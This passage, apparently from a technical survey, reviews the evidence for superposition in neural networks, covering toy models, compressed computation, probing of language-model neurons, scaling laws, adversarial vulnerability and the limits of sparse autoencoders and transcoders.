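Polysemantic neurons can also form when a network has room for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte's team found that the random starting weights happen to connect several features most strongly to the same neuron, and that training can preserve this arrangement if it includes noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, adds that Lecomte's team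 proved that a constant fraction of these collisions can result in polysemantic neurons even if neurons outnumber features.

A simplified calculation shows why collisions are common. If 100 features each start out most strongly connected to a random one of 100 neurons, about 26 of the neurons will be shared by two or more features. Even with 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will collide on average.

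The starting weights and biases can also reduce polysemanticity. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) started training with negative biases. A large fraction of the neurons then responded to only one feature each, even in networks with fewer neurons than features. This did not happen without the negative biases, and the loss was no higher with them. So two networks can do a task equally well but differ in how polysemantic they are.

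Polysemantic neurons may therefore also come from random initialization, not only from superposition or rotated directions. To show that a layer is in superposition, researchers would have to count the features they can recover from it, which is easy only when the features are known.

### Computing absolute values

The 2022 network only stored features and read them back, so to test computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. The features ranged from −1 to 1, and the hidden layer had a ReLU. A network without superposition needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Given three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution.

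They then gave the network 100 features of decreasing importance and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features if no neurons were shared. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, neurons served several and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, neurons for the most important features tended to serve a single feature, while others were highly polysemantic.

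The weights showed how two features, A and B, could share a neuron. In one example, the neuron's input weights are 2 from A and −1/2 from B, and its output weights are 1/2 to the output for A and 2 to the output for B. If A is 1 and B is absent, the neuron's value is 2. The output for A is then 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is correct, but the output for B receives 2 × 2 = 4 when it should be zero. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's value is 1/2. The output for B is then 1, which is correct, and the output for A receives only 1/4. A therefore interferes with B much more than B does with A. A second neuron corrects the larger error by activating when A is present and lowering the output for B below zero, which the final ReLU then sets to zero.

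This was the first evidence that training can find shared computation. It did not measure how much the sharing helped, because networks trained at different sparsities solve different tasks, so their losses are not comparable. *Compressed Computation* also argues that such set-ups involve little real computation, and that a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to distinguish computing in superposition from merely compressing the input.

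### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to make a stronger case. Its 50 ReLU neurons had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. Each feature was active on 1 percent of inputs, with values between −1 and 1, and entered the network as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and wrote back to it, and a direct path carried the input past them to the output. The target for each feature was x + ReLU(x), so the direct path could supply x and the neurons only had to supply ReLU(x).

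A simple solution without superposition assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all features about equally, producing about 1.6 for an input of 1 where the right answer was 2. Braun and colleagues wanted the network as a test case for parameter decomposition. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" rather than superposition.

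Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the direct path. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the path leaks a little of every feature into every other feature's output, and the neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the corrections. In this form they could change M at will, with three results:

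- When M was zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the simple solution.
- When they trained a network with M and then continued without it, its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution.
- When they filled M with random numbers, the loss fell as the numbers grew to a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again.

Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs without error bars. However, the limit on linear decoders supports the first result. The 100 outputs are weighted sums of 50 neurons, and without M the targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so at least half of their variance must remain unexplained. For features this rare, the simple solution's squared error is within 1 percent of that minimum, so sharing neurons could not have lowered it noticeably, even with perfect training.

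M makes the targets vary more along some directions than others, so a network that covers the 50 most variable directions can leave a smaller error than the simple solution does. This fits another observation by Bhagat and colleagues, that the neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space in which M reinforces the target. But they could not explain the network completely. Weights they constructed from M alone beat the simple solution but not the trained network.

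In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who worked on all three papers, removed the direct path, so that M was zero. They also trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalizes large errors more. Suppose one network has errors of 0 and 1 on two features, and another has 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28, which favours the first network. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours the second.

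When trained on squared error, the network again computed 50 of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the simple solution's. The standard deviation of the error across features fell from 99.9 percent of the mean error to about 3 percent. Every tested exponent between 2.5 and 8 had a similar effect.

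They then worked out how the network does it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its set average 0.34, and those to other neurons average −0.02. The output layer identifies a feature by which neurons are active. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the experimenters took the neuron values produced by one feature and moved them to the second feature's set. The strongest output was always the second feature's.

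Most of the trained network's performance can be reproduced with only three numbers: one weight for neurons in the set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output layer. A network built this way from the learned sets has a loss 1.13 times that of the trained one. Sets designed by hand to overlap as little as possible do about as well, at 1.12 times, while random sets that are not adjusted to reduce overlap reach 1.9 times. So the exact sets matter little, as long as they overlap evenly and not too much. The design resembles the random connections that Hänni and colleagues used to compute ANDs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that Gibson independently found similar codes in a network that only had to identify which inputs were active.

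This is good evidence of shared computation, but the limit on squared error applies to this network too, so it cannot do noticeably better than the simple solution by that measure. Sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones, because an active feature leaks through shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features. The network shrinks its correct outputs to about 81 percent of their proper size, which reduces the leakage. Sharing is worthwhile when the loss gives small errors little weight, as the fourth power does, or when a later step can remove many of them, as the final ReLU could in the 2022 networks. With squared error on a purely linear output, neither condition holds, so training does not favor sharing.

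The investigators read the sets of neurons from the weights, but they could have found the same sets by switching on one feature at a time and recording which neurons responded, because they knew the features and controlled the inputs.

### From small networks to large ones

When the features are known, researchers can test what causes superposition by changing only the sparsity, the importance or the loss and watching superposition appear or disappear. Several groups, including researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, replicated the basic results of 2022, so there is no doubt that training can produce superposition.

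But the experimenters choose the conditions that decide the result. They make the features rare and more numerous than the network's dimensions, and they reward the network for each one. The hypothesis leaves open whether a language model faces a similar task. If the model needs only a few shared variables, as in the animal-drawing example, we can learn little about it from a small network trained on thousands of separate features.

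The dispute over 50 neurons also makes it harder to apply these results to language models, because the choice of loss alone determined whether the same network shared its neurons. Language models use a loss based on the probability they give to the next token, rather than a squared or fourth-power error, and their later layers can correct small errors. This might favour sharing, but the experiments on small networks don't measure how much.

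Elhage and colleagues instead argued from similarities between their small networks and large ones. Many neurons in their absolute-value networks respond strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, and researchers had described neurons in language models similarly. They expected superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over to large models, but were much less sure about the polygons and the jumps during training. They also found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause errors as superposition formed. Large networks have this weakness too, but they acknowledged that it has other possible explanations.

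## Observations of trained networks without sparse dictionaries

Researchers don't choose a language model's features, so they have to infer them when looking for superposition. They may be able to show that feature directions overlap, that a decoder recovers the features despite the overlap, that the network uses the features, or that the recovered features outnumber the layer's dimensions.

### Three neurons for "social security"

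In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which means training linear probes that can each use only a few of a layer's neurons. They looked for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and are small by today's standards.

Their main evidence for superposition comes from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The models receive the parts as separate tokens, so some layer has to combine them. For each compound word, the probes found many single neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. But these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 inputs that most activated one "prime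 factors" neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Three neurons in the same layer respond to "social security", and each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of their activations separates "social security" nearly perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed. Suppose, for example, that "social security" gives each neuron a value of 1, and that other phrases can raise a neuron to 2 but never activate more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. The ANDs of Hänni and colleagues can be read from shared neurons for much the same reason.

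Phrases suit this scheme because any point in a text has only one most recent pair of tokens, so features for different pairs are never active together. This removes the most harmful kind of interference.

The result shows that features can be recovered from polysemantic neurons. It also suggests that the features overlap, since different phrases share neurons, but shared neurons alone do not prove overlap, as the rotated French and dogs example showed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive of a set of random directions, and the neurons predicted the compound words better. If the features had only been rotated at random, the neurons should have had no advantage.

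A probe that needs several neurons may also be detecting a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe would then need all three neurons, even though each had a single meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues state that proving superposition requires identifying more features than neurons. They studied 21 compound words, far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer. They argue that the full number of features must be larger, because language contains so many useful phrases and names. For instance, GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). This is plausible, but those neurons are spread over many layers, and so is the processing of a name, so a model could store information about millions of people without any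 one layer having a separate feature for each of them.

The weights provide some further support. In an idealised model of phrase detection, shared neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models showed this pattern much more than the rest. This is indirect evidence, since the pattern might have other causes, but it doesn't depend on which phrases the researchers chose to test.

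### One neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use the neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of text. They set individual neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing a French neuron from the 70-million-weight model raised its loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

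These experiments show that the models use the neurons, but each neuron appears to have a single meaning, so they are not examples of superposition. The evidence for "social security" shows only that an investigator can read the phrase from three neurons. A later layer might add up the same three neurons' activations, use a different combination, or not use the phrase at all.

### Superposition and the size of language models

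Larger language models predict text better, with loss falling as a power of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition helps explain this. They trained versions of the 2022 toy model with up to 10,240 features of different frequencies. Without changing the data, they weakened superposition by adding a training term that shrank the feature directions, or strengthened it with one that kept their lengths near 1.

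With weak superposition, the network represents about as many features as it has dimensions, and the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it drops. With strong superposition, it represents all the features. Well-spread directions in m dimensions come close to the Welch bound, so their squared overlaps are proportional to 1/m, and so is the loss. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, as in *Emergent phases of superposition*.

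The two cases predict different results for language. Suppose there are 50,000 features and their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as is roughly true of tokens. If a network of width m represents only the m most frequent features, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to ln(50,000/m). Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers this logarithm from 3.91 to 3.22, or by 18 percent, compared with a 50 percent reduction under strong superposition.

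Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of language models, which have between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = C/mᵅ + L₀,

where m is the width and L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width. L₀ could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset, but C and α had to be the same for all of them. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part that depends on width. For another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both values are much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than to the one for weak superposition.

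But the comparison treats each token as a feature, and Liu and colleagues measured directions only in the output head. This final weight matrix has one direction per token and computes each token's score as the dot product of its direction with the last activation. They conclude that the models are in strong superposition because every token's direction has a nonzero length and there are many more tokens than dimensions.

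In this layer, the token directions certainly overlap and outnumber the dimensions, and the model uses them to produce its output. However, the designers chose the vocabulary size and the width m before training, and tens of thousands of directions in a few thousand dimensions have to overlap whatever the network learns. The measured overlaps are not distinctive either, because their average square falls roughly as 1/m, and random directions have the same average.

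Recovery is also easier here than in a hidden layer. The output head needs to rank tokens, and two dimensions would be enough for it to give each of 50,000 tokens the highest score in turn, if the tokens' directions had equal length and were spread around a circle. Vocabulary size also doesn't show how many features a middle layer represents.

The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss also depends on how well the layers process the text. They mention an earlier model in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parts of a network do the same task and their errors average out. However, they think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. The fit is therefore evidence for superposition as a cause of scaling, but it can't establish how many features a hidden layer has.

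### Attacks on a network with known features

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked out how an attacker could exploit the overlap between features.

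Researchers trained a network to decide which of several classes has the most evidence in its input. The network first compresses the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Suppose the directions for classes A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). An input with evidence of 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C has the activation (0.8, 1). The dot products of this activation with the class directions are 0.8 for A, 1 for B and −0.14 for C, so the network correctly chooses B.

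An attacker now raises the evidence for C to 0.2. The activation becomes (0.94, 0.86), and the network outputs A, even though B still has the most evidence. C's direction overlaps positively with A's and negatively with B's, so raising the evidence for C changes the output from B to A. If the three directions were perpendicular, doing so would not change the scores for A and B.

In general, the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the dot product of its direction and the vector from the original class's direction to the target class's. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by a standard method that follows the network's gradients. The cosine similarity between the predicted and found attacks was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

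They also varied the amount of superposition. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer while leaving the correct answer the same. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 75.8 percent for four, 31.0 percent for six and 11.1 percent for eight. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so the experiment with equal numbers of dimensions and classes is the cleaner test. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

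The same explanation accounts for attacks that work on more than one network. Separately trained networks arranged uncorrelated classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. When the data strongly constrained which classes occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

In these networks, the features overlap, can be recovered, are used by the network, and outnumber the layer's dimensions. But the experimenters chose the features and gave the networks too few dimensions for them, so the results show that superposition can cause vulnerability, but not that trained networks have superposition.

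### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of several image classifiers. In one example, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". They tested whether the overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects. For a network with ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

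Part of this correlation follows from how the scores are computed. They are dot products with the class directions, so any attack that moves the activation from "truck" towards "car" changes the other scores in the predicted pattern. The experiment therefore tests whether real attacks move the activation in roughly that direction.

Unlike in the artificial task, giving the layer as many dimensions as there were classes did not stop the attacks. With ten dimensions, the classifier was right on 89.1 percent of ordinary images but only 13.8 percent of attacked ones. With two dimensions, it was right on 57.6 and 11.5 percent. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width, from 50.2 to 77.2 percent, and Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity. The results also mean that the shortage of dimensions in this layer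 was not the main reason the attacks succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers might be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

They found a similar pattern in classifiers without an inserted layer. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that contained 95 percent of the activations' variance from 29 to 6, while the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The layer still had 384 dimensions for ten classes, so this shows that directions can overlap even when a network doesn't have more features than dimensions.

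### Training networks to resist attacks

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks, called adversarial training, might reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and models trained without it had about twice as much interference on average. Vulnerability depended on the arrangement of features as well as their number, and dipped when the features formed opposite pairs.

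*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction to dropped features. In its toy models, adversarial training removed the features that small input changes could easily disturb, so fewer features had to share the same dimensions. The explanation has not yet been tested on real models.

Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute. They expected that the activations of a network with more superposition would be harder to reconstruct from a few latents. The error was lower for networks with more adversarial training, and they could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But dropping features would also make activations easier to reconstruct in a network that already had fewer features than dimensions. The result is therefore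 evidence that the activations became simpler, but not that the networks had more features than dimensions.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. It also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated an effective number of features from how evenly the total activation is spread over the latents. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten features, but if one has 90 percent of the total and the other nine split the rest equally, they count as about 1.7.

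By this measure, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features in small networks that had to distinguish only two classes. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 percent. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the early layers lost up to half their features while the later layers gained up to four times as many.

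The findings would conflict only if adversarial training always reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis studied a classifier with 1,000 classes, a hard task for which Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction. The two groups also measured different things. A network with spare dimensions can gain features without additional interference, so an increase in features doesn't show that superposition makes a network more robust.

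### Counting the features of a hidden layer

Bereska and colleagues also applied their measure to Pythia-70m. In one early layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives the effective number of features as 5,600, but a figure caption gives 10,000. Both numbers are well above the layer's roughly 500 dimensions.

This measure depends on the sparse autoencoder's latents. For the ten colours and ten shapes in 30 neurons, an autoencoder with one latent for every combination would give an effective number of 100, while one with separate latents for colours and shapes would give 20. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks rather than as a literal count.

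Shi and colleagues define a quantity that would settle the matter, the number of recoverable features per dimension for a given type of decoder and tolerance. Calculating it requires the true value of each feature on each input, which is usually unknown for trained networks. As of late 2026, no study appears to have shown that a hidden layer of a language model has more features than dimensions without relying on a learned dictionary.

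## What sparse dictionary methods find, and what that shows

Most estimates of the number of features in a language model come from sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can have millions of entries. Whether these estimates are evidence for superposition depends on how much they reflect the model rather than the autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of latent values, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the value of latent i and the rebuilt activation x̂ are

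fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where eᵢ is the direction along which the latent reads the activation, dᵢ is its entry in the dictionary, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the directions very long.

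In the layer where the directions for French, dogs and code are 120 degrees apart, a dictionary could have exactly these three directions. A text with a value of 2 for French and 0 for the others has the activation (2, 0). Its latents are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). If a text has a value of 2 for both French and dogs, its activation is (1, 1.73). Interference lowers the French and dogs latents to 1, so the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half of the activation.

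The penalty also shrinks the latent values. If the French latent has the value f on the first text, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 1.9 instead of 2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest latent values for each input and set the rest to zero.

The design takes its main assumptions from the superposition hypothesis, which says that features are directions whose contributions add up, that few are active at once, and that they outnumber the dimensions. Because of the last assumption, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used dictionaries wider than the layer they studied. If 512 neurons represent 4,000 features, a dictionary with 512 latents can't give each feature its own latent. The researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on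 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model.

They also kept the encoder about as simple as the network's own neurons, so that it would be unlikely to recover features the network itself can't access.

Training does not test whether features outnumber dimensions, because the researchers choose the dictionary's size in advance.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computes later activations from them. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. If a layer of neurons lies between two dictionaries, the effect of an earlier latent on a later one varies from input to input because the neurons are nonlinear.

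A transcoder replaces the layer of neurons. Its encoder reads the layer's input, and its decoder has to produce the layer's output from a few active latents. Dunefsky's team showed in 2024, as Shi and colleagues describe, why this makes connections easier to calculate. Suppose a latent in an early transcoder has the value z and writes along direction d, and an active latent in a later transcoder reads along direction e. The direct contribution of the first to the second is z × (d·e), where z changes with the input but the link strength d·e does not. If d is (1, 0.5) and e is (0.8, 0.4), then d·e is 1, and a latent value of 2 contributes 2.

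The link strength comes from the transcoders' weights rather than the network's, although it resembles a virtual weight. It describes the network only to the extent that the transcoders imitate the layers correctly, and the 2024 result puts no limit on how much imitation errors distort the links. The calculation also treats attention, which moves information between tokens, as fixed.

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs accurately while giving a poor description of how the layer computes them. Lindsey and others studied how a language model adds numbers and found a separate latent for each sum, like the entries of a lookup table. The layer itself may use a few general operations. Braun and colleagues give an example in which a transcoder divides a single linear map into ever more latents.

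### From many latents to many features

Researchers have since trained dictionaries on large commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained three on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao's team trained another on OpenAI's GPT-4, for which Shi and colleagues give the figures. Many latents in such dictionaries are "dead", meaning they are never active across a large sample of text.

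| Model | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

On average, fewer than 300 of the Sonnet latents were active on any one token. Some respond to very specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. That latent is also active for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Anthropic has not published the layer's width, but 11.7 million latents is far more than any plausible number of dimensions.

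These numbers depend on the size of the dictionary and how researchers train and test it, so they are not counts of features. For the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of live latents grew more than tenfold as the dictionary grew. Gao's team found that up to 90 percent of latents in wide dictionaries died without preventive measures, such as training dead latents on the part of the activation that the others fail to rebuild. At that rate, the GPT-4 dictionary would have 1.6 million live latents instead of about 15 million. Templeton and colleagues tested their latents on ten million tokens, so a latent for something that occurs less than once in that many tokens may count as dead even if it works.

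Inferring superposition from many interpretable latents assumes that each latent stands for a separate feature of the network. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov's team tested this assumption on artificial data with two features, using points drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The loss can therefore be lower with hundreds of latents per feature than with one.

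Many latents in language models appear to be combinations of other latents. Leask's team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55 percent of the directions' variance. The second autoencoder still had three times as many latents as the layer's 768 dimensions, but the researchers chose that number too.

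The finding that latents are easier to interpret than neurons is also weak evidence for superposition, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a neuron is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

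Finding interpretable directions also doesn't require a wide dictionary. *ICA Lens* (2026) found them with independent component analysis, an older statistical method that in its usual form returns no more directions than there are dimensions.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If a dictionary reflects what a network has learned, it should get worse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of several sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained a TopK autoencoder on the activations.

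To score a latent, one language model described it from examples. A model then used the description to predict whether the latent was active at marked tokens in texts. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Latents can fail this test, since scores fell nearly to chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

In Sam Marks's earlier test on Pythia-70m, by contrast, the random network's latents looked bad. Two findings by Heap and colleagues help reconcile the results. First, latents from small random models scored lower than those from trained models, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Second, latents of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A latent that responds only to "man" gets a high automated score because it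 is easy to describe, but Marks did not regard it as a sign of learning.

The autoencoders also differed. Heap and colleagues' main experiments allowed only 32 latents to be active at a time. There were about 500 dimensions and 64 latents per dimension, so the average latent was active on 0.1 percent of tokens. Most latents therefore could not be active on more than a tenth of tokens, the way Marks's were.

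The results from random networks don't refute superposition. Tokens outnumber dimensions, so token features may already be in superposition when they enter the network, and random layers may preserve them. Heap and colleagues consider this one possible explanation. But if it is correct, interpretable latents can outnumber dimensions in a network that has learned nothing.

Networks that play board games allow a stricter test because researchers know the board position. Karvonen's team trained dictionaries on a network that predicts chess moves and measured how well single latents identified facts about the board. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on a random one, while linear probes scored 0.98 on the trained network. So dictionaries detect what training has produced, but they miss much of the board information that linear probes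 recover.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. In one control, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For one type of autoencoder with 73,728 latents, trained on a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions, the results were:

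| Directions | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| fixed at random | 0.43–0.57 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.55–0.56 |

The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent, and guessing would give 0.5. The editing test changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for instance, without changing its answer about which language people speak there. Automated descriptions of latents scored 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one that stayed close to its random start.

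High scores for detection and interpretability don't show that a dictionary has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of latents will match a given concept by chance.

However, the directions in the middle row of the table are less random than they sound. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. This control shows that good scores don't require accurate directions, but the directions may still have learned a great deal. When they learned nothing, reconstruction and editing were much worse. Makelov's team also found that fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones in another task, which required changing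 a GPT-2 model's behaviour with a few precise edits. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders in general.

They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, each autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them frequent ones. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. The data were designed to be in superposition, so these failures are not evidence against superposition.

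### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary splits a feature when it represents that feature with several narrow latents. In one GPT-2 dictionary, Makelov's team found the order of two names in a sentence, a simple two-valued property, spread over at least ten latents. Most of these latents responded to separate sets of sentences with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the network uses such latents for different purposes.

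Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "elephant" has the direction (0, 1). Suppose also that every text about elephants is about animals. A text about a dog then has the activation (1, 0), and a text about an elephant has (1, 1). With one latent for each feature, the elephant text activates both latents, and the penalty is 2λ.

In a better dictionary, the first latent reads along (1, −1) and writes (1, 0), while the second reads along (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). The dog text activates only the first latent and the elephant text only the second, each with a value of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty for the elephant text falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, which is λ times the length of (1, 1). The first latent still looks like an animal latent because it responds only to animals, but it is 0 for every elephant text.

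Chanin's team, who gave the general form of this argument, found an example in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words that begin with S was active on most of them but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Absorption rates, averaged over letters, reached about 35 percent and rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. These figures come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

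One attempted fix, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part, and so on. The first part therefore can't use specialised latents later in the dictionary to represent what its general latents miss. On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. But on board games, where the correct features are known, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other types.

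Both failures can occur without superposition. The animal and elephant directions are perpendicular and fit into two dimensions, and the two-cluster data had far fewer features than dimensions. The failures occur because the dictionary's objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, regardless of what the network does.

### Different runs, different latents

If a dictionary recovered a fixed set of features, training it again from different random starting values should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both their reading and writing directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 30 percent of their latents for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per run, and 42 percent for Pythia-160M, with 32,000. Even after nine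 runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a given run had no match in any of the others, and some of those were easy to interpret.

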